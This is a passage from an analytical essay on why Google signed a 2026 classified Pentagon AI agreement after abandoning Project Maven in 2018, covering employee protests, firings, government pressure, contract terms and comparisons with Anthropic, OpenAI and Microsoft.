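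That December, the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise, let employers bar staff from using work email for union activity. Google was among the companies that had asked for this, according to The Verge's *Labor board rolls back employee email rights after Google recommendation* (2019). After some employees formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, Google asked the people who ran email discussion groups to moderate them for disruptive language, Input reported. Google replied that its moderation guidelines dated from 2019 and were unrelated to the union.

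In 2024 Google began removing scores and down votes from Memegen, its meme board, after arguments there about the war in Gaza. Employees could still post and make fun of the company, according to WRAL's *Google to Tone Down Message Board After Employees Feud*. But one employee complained that the changes "will kill Memegen" and that this was the intention, and more than 8,000 colleagues liked the post. During the Maven protest, managers reportedly used memes to judge how much staff were talking about the project. Without scores, neither managers nor employees can easily see how many people agree with a complaint.

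Laura Nolan, the Dublin engineer who quit over Maven, thinks Google restricted these channels because of what happened in 2018. She told a reporter that the company "very much started to crack down on internal communication", closing many mailing lists and the internal social network. "It is harder to organize internally now," she said.

Nolan saw the protest firsthand, since she signed the letter and campaigned against Maven inside the company, according to ICRAC's *Laura Nolan*. But she left in 2018, so she must have learned of most later changes from other people. Google also had other reasons for some of those changes. The social network ran on Google+, which Google closed to the public in 2019 because few people used it, and it retired the business version in 2023. Staff had also been fighting bitterly online since at least 2017, when an engineer's memo about the company's diversity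 policies caused an uproar. Still, employees had fewer ways to reach thousands of colleagues in 2026 than in 2018.

Organisers had to work around these curbs, which suggests that the curbs weakened the protest. Turner, for example, recruited signatories for his petition through private messages.

The restrictions did not silence people inside Google DeepMind, though. Turner kept posting arguments against the deal in the laboratory's discussion channel, where they drew what he calls unusually strong support. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that some colleagues later used his posts to hint, in a way they could deny, that they would leave if Google signed. The restrictions probably did more to stop the protest from spreading to the rest of the company, where most of the Maven letter's signatures must have come from.

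### The firings of 2019 and 2024

The engineers who refused to build the air gap in 2018 kept their jobs, and colleagues admired them for refusing. But in 2019, days before Thanksgiving, Google fired four employees who had campaigned against its dealings with US Customs and Border Protection, including an engineer called Laurence Berland. Google said that they had broken its data security rules, partly by looking at and sharing details of other employees' work and calendars, according to KQED's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize*. It soon fired a fifth employee, Kathryn Spiers, who had written a pop-up message reminding colleagues of their right to organise. Google said she had abused her access to internal tools.

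A year later the labour board filed a complaint accusing Google of illegally spying on several organisers and then firing Berland and Spiers, Fortune (2020) reported. Berland reached a private settlement, which the board approved in July 2021, according to Fortune (2021).

The other claims went to trial that August. The case exposed Project Vivian, which Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* describes as a secret campaign to crush union organising at Google between 2018 and 2020. The judge ordered Google to release 1,507 documents about its work with an anti-union consulting firm. But in 2022 six workers settled, and the judge dismissed the case. Their lawyer told Dave and Love that they were emotionally exhausted from fighting the company.

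Google denied wrongdoing throughout and argued that employees had no right to dictate whom it did business with. The workers settled, so no judge ruled on that argument in their case. Employees who later protested against a Google contract could not cite a ruling that the firings had been illegal, and they knew a challenge could take more than two years.

In April 2024 employees staged sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, against Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with Israel. Claims Journal reported that the workers filed a complaint with the labour board, alleging that Google had unfairly fired about 50 people or put them on leave. The workers said the Israeli military was using the system with lethal effect in Gaza, which Google denied.

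Firing even a few people can weaken a protest, because other employees can't be sure what they could be fired for. Employees in 2026 therefore had reason to protest more cautiously, and some did. Only about half of the early signatories of the joint letter gave their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Several critics of the 2026 agreement spoke to reporters anonymously.

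But Google fired people in 2019 and 2024 for allegedly misusing its systems or disrupting its offices, not merely for signing a letter, and there is no public report that it fired anyone for opposing the 2026 agreement. Turner campaigned against the deal for two months, messaged the heads of Google and its AI laboratory, and then left by his own choice. The firings therefore explain the absence of sit-ins in 2026 better than they explain the shortage of signatures, since signing was still fairly safe. Nervous employees, especially those who needed a work visa, might still have feared that signing would get them fired.

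### Layoffs and scarce researchers

Laura Nolan also said layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened employees' position. She said companies want to move money into AI and think it "may even be able to replace engineers". The Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to the same reporter agreed that automation was making it harder to mount the kind of resistance that had stopped Maven.

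Employees risk less by opposing their employer if they expect to find an equally good job within a month. Google announced about 12,000 job cuts in January 2023 and has made smaller rounds of cuts since, so its engineers have good reason to feel less secure than they did in 2018.

However, the company's headcount grew by nearly 9,000 in the year to March 2026, reaching what AdExchanger (2026) noted was an all-time high. Its quarterly profit almost doubled over the same year, to $62.6 billion. This growth doesn't protect any particular employee, because a company can lay off one team while hiring another. But it does mean that Google was not short of work, and that the layoffs explanation depends more on how employees felt than on how many jobs there were. Nobody has published figures showing whether employees in teams with recent layoffs were less likely to sign.

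The job market has moved in the opposite direction for leading AI researchers. Brookings' *Researchers United*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model. The essay says this number has grown, but that very few people can advance the technology and the best of them earn $5 million a year or more. It concludes that losing staff could be fatal to an AI laboratory, which gives researchers unusual influence over what their employers do. An investor whose work involves talking to researchers may overrate them, but laboratories would be unlikely to pay such sums for people they could easily replace.

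Lovely thinks this influence is near its peak. AI researchers are trying to build systems that can do AI research, and if they succeed, their employers will be able to replace them with computer chips. He expects that to take longer than some people in the industry do, but advises researchers to use their leverage while they have it. Employees at Google DeepMind similarly told Steinhorn that they want to unionise now, before companies claim that researchers are replaceable too.

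Scarcity also gives Google a strong reason to pay people to stay. According to a New York Times report that Lovely quotes, when DeepMind's founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. Researchers who are hard to replace can therefore have a lot of unvested stock to lose by leaving.

The job market therefore helps to explain why so few ordinary engineers protested, but not why Google ignored the researchers who did, since their bargaining position had improved. Turner had hoped that a few stars would threaten to leave, and none is known to have done so before the signing. Google received hundreds of objections from people it valued, but it apparently had no clear reason to expect that those hardest to replace would leave.

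### What an engineer could refuse to do

Google needed particular engineers to train Maven's software on drone images and visit the analysts who would use it. It also needed engineers to build the air gap, which more sensitive contracts required. BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported that in March 2018 Google had a security certificate covering almost 80% of government cloud contracts, but Amazon and Microsoft had the higher one needed to hold sensitive or classified data. The nine engineers who refused to build the air gap were therefore obstructing Google's entry into a market it badly wanted.

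By 2026 Google had already built nearly everything the Pentagon wanted, including Gemini and air-gapped equipment that had been ready for about a year. A group of nine employees therefore could not have delayed the agreement by declining an assignment.

Staff could still refuse a few tasks. Under the reported terms, Google must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Engineers will have to do that work and prepare new versions of Gemini for classified networks. Google could probably find others to do these jobs, as it could have with the air gap, but the people who maintain safety filters may be among the staff most likely to object.

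Alternatively, many people could slow down work on Gemini itself, as in the "research strikes" that union supporters were considering. Those workers told the Guardian, which Lovely quotes, that they would carry on with minor updates to avoid detection. Secrecy would protect the strikers but weaken the strike, because AI research often goes slowly for ordinary reasons, and managers who did not know they were facing a protest would have no reason to change a Pentagon contract in response.

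This difference in the work is real, but it explains less about the two outcomes than it seems to. Refusals did not stop Maven, because the engineers who built its software kept working until the contract lapsed. Google also claimed that it was only providing open-source software, which the Pentagon could have kept using without Google's help. Google gave way in 2018 mainly because of lost trust and bad publicity, and staff can cause both without having a specific task to refuse.

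The change may have mattered more to the protesters than to Google. Maven had a name, a team and a single purpose, so an employee could oppose it and still be proud of everything else Google did. Opposing military use of Gemini means objecting to one use of a product that thousands of colleagues work on. More people contribute to Gemini and might protest, but each contributes a smaller part and can more easily feel that the Pentagon's use of it has little to do with them.

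### A renewal date and a secret negotiation

The Maven protesters had the advantage of a contract with a known length, which Google could simply let run out.

The April letter had no such opening. Bloomberg reported the letter at 12:10 p.m. Washington time on Monday 27 April. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites a source who put the signing at 4 p.m. that day, without naming a time zone. Pichai therefore had less than four hours after the first report to consider the letter if the source meant Washington time, or less than seven if the source meant California time. He could hardly have reversed two months of negotiation in that time, even if he had wanted to.

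But Turner and his colleagues began petitioning Jeff Dean in late February, long before that letter. At that point Google had signed nothing for classified work and could have refused it without breaking any agreement. In that respect they had a better opportunity than the Maven protesters, who were trying to stop work that had already begun. Although bad timing can explain why the April letter failed, it can't explain why nine weeks of earlier pressure produced no binding limits.

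Secrecy explains more of the difference. In 2018 the objectors knew what Google was building, when the contract had begun and, eventually, what it was worth. The objectors in 2026 had only press reports and managers' assurances to rely on, and most of their colleagues had no reason to act quickly.

The secrecy also affected when people resigned. About a dozen employees left over Maven while Google was still deciding, so managers could see that resignations were mounting and that giving way might stop them. The four people who resigned publicly in 2026 did so after Google had signed its agreement with the Pentagon. The company could win them back only by reopening that agreement, and most of them had objections that no new contract would have met.

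The protesters had more than 31 weeks between the signing and early December, over twice as long as the open campaign against Maven lasted, but the agreement has not changed. Neither Google nor the Pentagon has said when it ends. If staff learned of a renewal date, they could campaign against renewal, which Google could refuse without breaking a contract, as in 2018.

### The Google DeepMind letter of 2024

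The 2024 letter is a useful test of staff power because it came before the 2026 agreement and from the staff who were hardest for Google to replace. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind asked its leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were using the lab's technology through Google Cloud, to cut off any that were, and to set up a body to prevent such uses in future. They wrote that their concerns were not about "the geopolitics of any particular conflict", though they linked to reporting on Google's contract with the Israeli military.

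According to TIME, Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, replied at a staff meeting in June that Google DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers had to obey its terms of service. The signatories told TIME that by August they had received no meaningful response. The contracts continued, and within a year Google had dropped its promise on weapons.

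About 5% of DeepMind's staff signed the letter, about the same share as signed the Maven letter across Google. The signatories had scarce skills, and Google's list of forbidden applications was still in force, so they were asking the company to apply a policy it already had. Those advantages were not enough, but the letter stayed out of the press for three months and the rest of the company did not join in. It also began circulating soon after Google fired the Nimbus protesters, which may have discouraged bolder tactics.

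The failure of the 2024 letter suggests that a protest confined to the laboratory puts less pressure on Google than one that spreads through the company and into the newspapers, even if the laboratory's staff are much harder to replace. The letter came more than a year and a half before the Pentagon's demand for any lawful use, so that demand cannot be the only reason Google stopped giving way to its employees.

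## Did Google have less room to refuse in 2026?

Google had less room to refuse the Pentagon in 2026 than in 2018, but more than it seems to have used. When Google gave up Maven, the US government had not punished any AI company for turning down military work. By April 2026, the government had tried to shut Anthropic out of federal and military business for insisting on two limits. But Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, and OpenAI had persuaded the Pentagon to accept a firmer limit on surveillance than the one reported in Google's agreement.

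### Rivals ready to take the work

If Google had refused, the Pentagon would still have had capable models, because OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply theirs for classified work. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon also announced agreements on 1 May with Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and a start-up called Reflection. A Google executive could reasonably ask whether a refusal would achieve anything beyond sending the work to a competitor.

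But the Pentagon could replace Google in 2018 too. Palantir became Maven's main supplier, and the programme is now worth $13 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google's executives must have expected the Pentagon to find someone else, and they let the contract lapse anyway. The availability of other suppliers therefore can't explain why Google gave up the first contract and signed the second.

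Google may even have been harder to replace in 2026 than in 2018, because few companies build leading general-purpose models. Several of the companies on the Pentagon's list mainly sell chips or computing power. Of the four AI labs that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the new terms, Anthropic had refused, and Google had not yet decided.

The Pentagon also needed time to replace Claude, which it already used. Claude was initially the only model available on classified networks, according to a New York Times story in the Miami Herald. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-June, more than three months after the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. Emil Michael, who had led the talks with Anthropic, said on 1 May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", a view that would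 have given him some reason to bargain with Google.

The other suppliers mattered more to Google as protection from criticism. Nolan pointed out that the company could now say it was hardly alone in accepting such terms, whereas the press and the protesters in 2018 had concentrated on Google. But Google had less of this protection when it signed than a week later. When it signed, the Pentagon had publicly confirmed classified deals with only OpenAI and xAI. Five more companies joined the list four days later, and some suppliers were still settling the details. Google's executives may have known what the others were negotiating, but by signing, Google helped make the terms look normal.

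### Pressure from the government

The public record shows that Google was under pressure, but not that anyone threatened it. Hegseth's January memo applied to every AI supplier, so Google knew that the Pentagon would soon demand permission to use its AI for any lawful purpose. In late February, Google saw what the government might do to a company that refused.

The announcement against Anthropic also affected Google directly. Hegseth said that military contractors could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic, and Google is a military contractor that has invested in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter of 4 March covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Before that letter, Google might have had to choose between the Pentagon and a valuable partner.

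In March, some officials told the New York Times that they doubted Google's reliability because it had dropped Maven. Their doubts gave the company a reason to be accommodating but were not a threat. Nolan mentioned the argument that refusing the terms could bring "significant legal and business risks", without attributing it to anyone at Google. Google has publicly presented the agreement as work it is proud of, but it would probably have done so even if it had signed out of fear, so its statements don't show whether it felt free to refuse.

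Two other sources of pressure can only be inferred. One is Google's business with the rest of the federal government. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that each agency could buy Gemini for 47 cents. Google was evidently willing to give up revenue at first to become a regular supplier. Trump's order against Anthropic covered every federal agency, and a similar order against Google would have undone that effort.

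An administration could also use antitrust law to reward or punish Google. The Justice Department had no antitrust case against Google in 2018. It sued over search in 2020 and over advertising technology in 2023, and judges ruled in both cases that Google had broken the law. In September 2025 the judge in the search case refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but both disputes continued into 2026. Judges decide what Google must do, but the Justice Department decides what to ask for, whether to settle and whether to appeal.

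Alex Turner mentioned the antitrust cases in the memo in which he predicted that Google would accept the Pentagon's terms. Google did accept them, but that doesn't show that the cases were the reason, and no public evidence connects the cases with the Gemini negotiations. Still, Google's lawyers would have been careless not to consider the risk, and an executive can act on such a risk without anyone mentioning it.

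Trump was also president in 2018, and Google left Maven without any known penalty. In 2026, the government had just punished a company in the same position. Fear of the government therefore explains the change better than the presence of rivals does, though the evidence that Google acted on that fear is circumstantial.

### What the contracts were worth

Neither contract was worth much to a company of Google's size. Alphabet does not publish its revenue from defence or government customers, so the table uses the sums and ceilings that are public.

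| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract in dispute | $15 million for Google over 18 months | Up to $200 million |
| Alphabet's revenue in the previous year | $111 billion | $403 billion |
| Time Alphabet needed to take in the contract's value | A little over an hour | A little over four hours |
| Pentagon's main cloud contract | JEDI, up to $10 billion over ten years for one winner | Its successor, up to $9 billion until 2028 among four suppliers |
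| Google Cloud's annual revenue | $5.8 billion (2018) | $59 billion (2025) |

The $200 million is a maximum, and the Pentagon did not specify in its May announcements how much, if anything, it was paying the companies, according to Breaking Defense.

The Pentagon's JEDI contract was worth more to Google in 2018, relative to the size of Google Cloud, than its successor is now. JEDI was worth up to $1 billion a year on average, about a sixth of the division's 2018 revenue. An equal share of the successor contract would bring Google at most about $400 million a year, less than 1% of the division's 2025 revenue. If contract size had decided the matter, Google should have been more eager to please the Pentagon in 2018.

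However, Google was unlikely to win JEDI, whereas by 2026 it had the certificates, the equipment and a place among the suppliers. It had also given up a $15 million share of Maven, a programme now worth $13 billion, and Palantir got much of the business. Google's executives might well have concluded from this that refusing a small contract can lose a company much more business later.

That is a guess about what they expected, since no public document shows how much Google hoped to earn from classified work. The agreement itself was worth too little to explain the decision. The hope of winning a larger share of the Pentagon's budget, which Biddle put at nearly a trillion dollars, might explain it, but Google's sales team had similar hopes during the Maven contract.

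### The case for arming democracies

Google's leaders may simply have believed that supplying the Pentagon was right. Hassabis argued in 2025 that democratic values were under threat and that Google had a duty to help. Since the Maven protests, Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Chinese laboratories had become serious competitors.

The best case for military AI starts with the war in Ukraine, where both sides came to depend on cheap drones and jammed the radio links between the drones and their pilots. A drone is more useful if its software can finish an attack after the link is lost. An army that waits for perfect software may lose soldiers and territory to an enemy that doesn't wait. China's government can require its companies to help its armed forces, so if American laboratories stay out, only the American military goes without such help. OpenAI's *Our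 agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argued similarly that the American military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are adopting AI. Supporters add that an elected government should decide how a democracy defends itself, rather than AI executives whom nobody elected.

These are good reasons to supply an army, but a supplier can act on them without accepting every lawful use. In its response to Hegseth, Anthropic wrote that it had supported American forces since June 2024 and had "every intention of continuing to do so", but it also refused to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

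The argument about China is an especially weak reason to accept loose terms on domestic surveillance. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would not help China or Russia win a war, and freedom from such surveillance is part of what distinguishes democracies from their rivals.

Limits on weapons are harder to defend, because they could leave an army with less capable drones than its enemy has. Amodei answered that today's models are too unreliable to fight without human control. If they become reliable, a supplier that used this argument would have to drop its limit or find another reason for it. The Pentagon can also fairly object that a supplier might be too slow to lift its limit during a war.

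Conviction can therefore explain why Google wanted military work, and perhaps why it wanted more than in 2018, but it can't easily explain why Google accepted "should not" wording on surveillance. Four companies' decisions in 2025 and 2026 help test this explanation and the others.

### Anthropic's business after its refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the White House did the company much less damage than seemed likely in early March, when Axios published *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). More than half of this, $17 billion, came in the third quarter.

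Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the Pentagon's designation. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue growth of about 144% in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the designation, and 47% in the third. Those rates imply that revenue rose from roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in a later funding round, according to GovConWire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO* (2026).

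Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment related to its financing. Neither loss is evidence that refusing the Pentagon ruined its business.

The refusal may have attracted customers. The Decoder reported that some ChatGPT users cancelled their accounts after OpenAI's deal and moved to Claude, which reached number one in Apple's App Store. App Store rankings depend on downloads over a short period, so this can explain only a little of the growth.

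Anthropic told investors that the dispute might cause "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that customers might delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Companies list many risks before selling shares because investors can sue over omissions, but Anthropic had good grounds for this warning. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying. The government later lifted the restrictions. These events show how much harm a government can do to an AI company in a short time, though they do not prove that the restrictions were a punishment for the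 refusal.

Anthropic grew despite its dispute with the government, but Google might not have fared as well. A court order blocked some of the government's measures against Anthropic from late March, and demand for the company's models was growing extremely fast. Nobody can measure how much more it would have earned without the dispute. The government had more ways to put pressure on Google, including its antitrust cases against the company, although Google also had a huge advertising business that did not depend on the Pentagon.

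Google also had to decide on 27 April, before any second-quarter results were out. But as an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, Google was better placed than most to judge how Anthropic was doing. Anthropic's experience shows that at least one AI company could afford to refuse. It remains uncertain whether Google could have done so without unacceptable losses, though it was by far the richer of the two.

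### How OpenAI reopened its contract

OpenAI announced its agreement on Friday 27 February and was changing it by Monday. Its employees had questioned the deal in public, and customers were leaving. Nolan reported that at least one senior employee resigned over it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, tried to answer critics on X and then approached Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told his staff that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed to announce the deal on Friday and it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

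The original terms allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. That ban did not clearly cover information that anyone can buy. Axios pointed out that this would have left location, web browsing and financial data from brokers available for use.

On 2 March OpenAI published two additional clauses. Under the first, the Pentagon "shall not" intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon states its understanding that this ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal information bought from companies. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement.

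A Pentagon office that used a model to profile a million Americans from purchased phone records would probably be breaking its contract under OpenAI's revised terms, whereas Google's reported terms say only that it "should not" do this.

The new clauses still have gaps. An official might argue that surveillance was incidental rather than deliberate, or that the words "consistent with applicable laws" prohibit only what was already illegal. Tech Policy Press asked what counts as mass domestic surveillance under the contract and which forms OpenAI thinks the law permits.

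The additions also left the weapons clause unchanged. It bars the Pentagon from letting OpenAI's models independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI argued that it could safely rely on other measures, because it supplied its models only through the cloud and autonomous weapons would need them on board. It also said that the contract locked in the current rules, so the Pentagon could not escape them by changing its policy.

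Another document suggests that OpenAI could refuse a request without losing the contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of the contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording in a draft and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. It is unclear whether the document was a draft, because a government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that it was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon dropped a term similar to the one that obliges Google to help adjust its safety filters.

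OpenAI won its surveillance clauses eight weeks before Google signed, while the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic. OpenAI also said it had asked for its original terms to be open to every AI company. Google could therefore have cited a recent example when asking for a "shall not" clause on surveillance. Fear of the Pentagon is a poor explanation for why Google accepted weaker terms than its competitor had just received.

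This comparison calls for caution. In early March the Pentagon urgently needed a replacement for Claude and was trying to reassure the public about spying, so it may have been more flexible then than in April. OpenAI and the Pentagon had not formally signed the new clauses when Axios reported them, though OpenAI said in September that its signed agreement contained its restrictions. The full text of Google's agreement is secret and might include something similar. Biddle found an entirely blacked-out section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment and no such section in the papers released on Google, but The Intercept was still waiting for Google's classified agreement.

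OpenAI's case also doesn't show what staff can achieve without help, because employees, customers and civil liberties critics all complained at the same time, and the company had a consumer product that people could quickly cancel.

### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

Microsoft has withdrawn services from a military it was already supplying. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military for more than a year. That month some of them occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired several protesters.

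On 25 September, Smith told staff that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report. He said the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry.

Smith credited the reporting, and the order of events supports him. Staff had protested for months with limited results, and Microsoft acted seven weeks after journalists described a specific use that appeared to break its rules. But the protests had kept attention on the subject and made it harder for managers to ignore the new evidence.

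Microsoft had several advantages that Google lacked in 2026. Its terms of service already prohibited the conduct, so it did not have to negotiate a limit. The data was in its own data centres in Europe, where it could check how much storage the unit used without reading the contents. A supplier to an air-gapped network can't check even storage use. Israel's government also had much less power over Microsoft than the American government has over Google.

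Seven months later, Microsoft was on the Pentagon's list of companies that had accepted any lawful use. It had cut off some of a foreign army's services over surveillance, then agreed to let its own government decide which uses were acceptable. This suggests that the customer's power over the supplier matters, though it's only one company and the contracts concerned different products. But that power can't be the whole explanation, because Google kept its own Israeli contract, Nimbus, and fired people who protested against it.

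### Google's exit from the drone contest

Google turned down Pentagon work in 2026. On 11 February, a few weeks after submitting a successful proposal, it told the government it was leaving the $100 million drone swarm contest. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review.

Google officially blamed a lack of resources for its withdrawal from the drone swarm project. A spokesperson said it wanted to concentrate on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. The ethics review probably mattered too, because Google could hardly have been short of engineers for a project it had chosen to enter about a month before. But resources may also have been a reason, and the records don't show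 how much weight the review carried.

Google is not known to have suffered for leaving, and the Pentagon signed the classified agreement with the company eleven weeks later. Google was therefore able to refuse at least one military project on ethical grounds after Hegseth's January memo.

This decision is also hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the conviction argument. If Google's leaders thought that democracies urgently needed autonomous drones, they had a strong reason to stay in the contest. More likely, they supported military work in general but disliked this project. Anthropic's behaviour was equally mixed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that the company entered the same contest while fighting for its red lines.

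However, leaving a contest is much easier than refusing a standard contract term. Other competitors remained, including OpenAI, xAI and Palantir. Google gave a practical reason for leaving and did not challenge the Pentagon's right to decide how to use what it buys. It also left 13 days before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, when refusing looked less dangerous. The withdrawal is evidence about Google's internal review, not the power of protest, because the public learned of it only on 28 April and nobody has reported a staff campaign against the project.

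### Which explanations survive

Fear of the government and belief in the work are both plausible reasons why Google decided to supply Gemini for classified work, which was a separate decision from accepting the particular terms. Both motives grew stronger between 2018 and 2026, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each one mattered. Hopes of future contracts probably contributed, but Google had those in 2018 as well. The presence of rivals made it easier for Google to defend signing, but didn't force it to sign.

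None of these reasons explains the terms very well. A company that feared the Pentagon or believed in its mission could still have asked for the surveillance clauses that OpenAI had won. Google may have asked and failed, which outsiders could not know. Or it may have been unwilling to object when some officials already considered it unreliable because of Maven.

Google was also under less public pressure than OpenAI. Nolan found that Google's agreement had received less scrutiny, even inside the company, and the Google DeepMind researcher she interviewed suspected the company hoped that "people have moved on" after the anger at OpenAI. Altman went back to the Pentagon within three days of announcing a deal, as customers were leaving OpenAI. Google has not announced any attempt to do the same.
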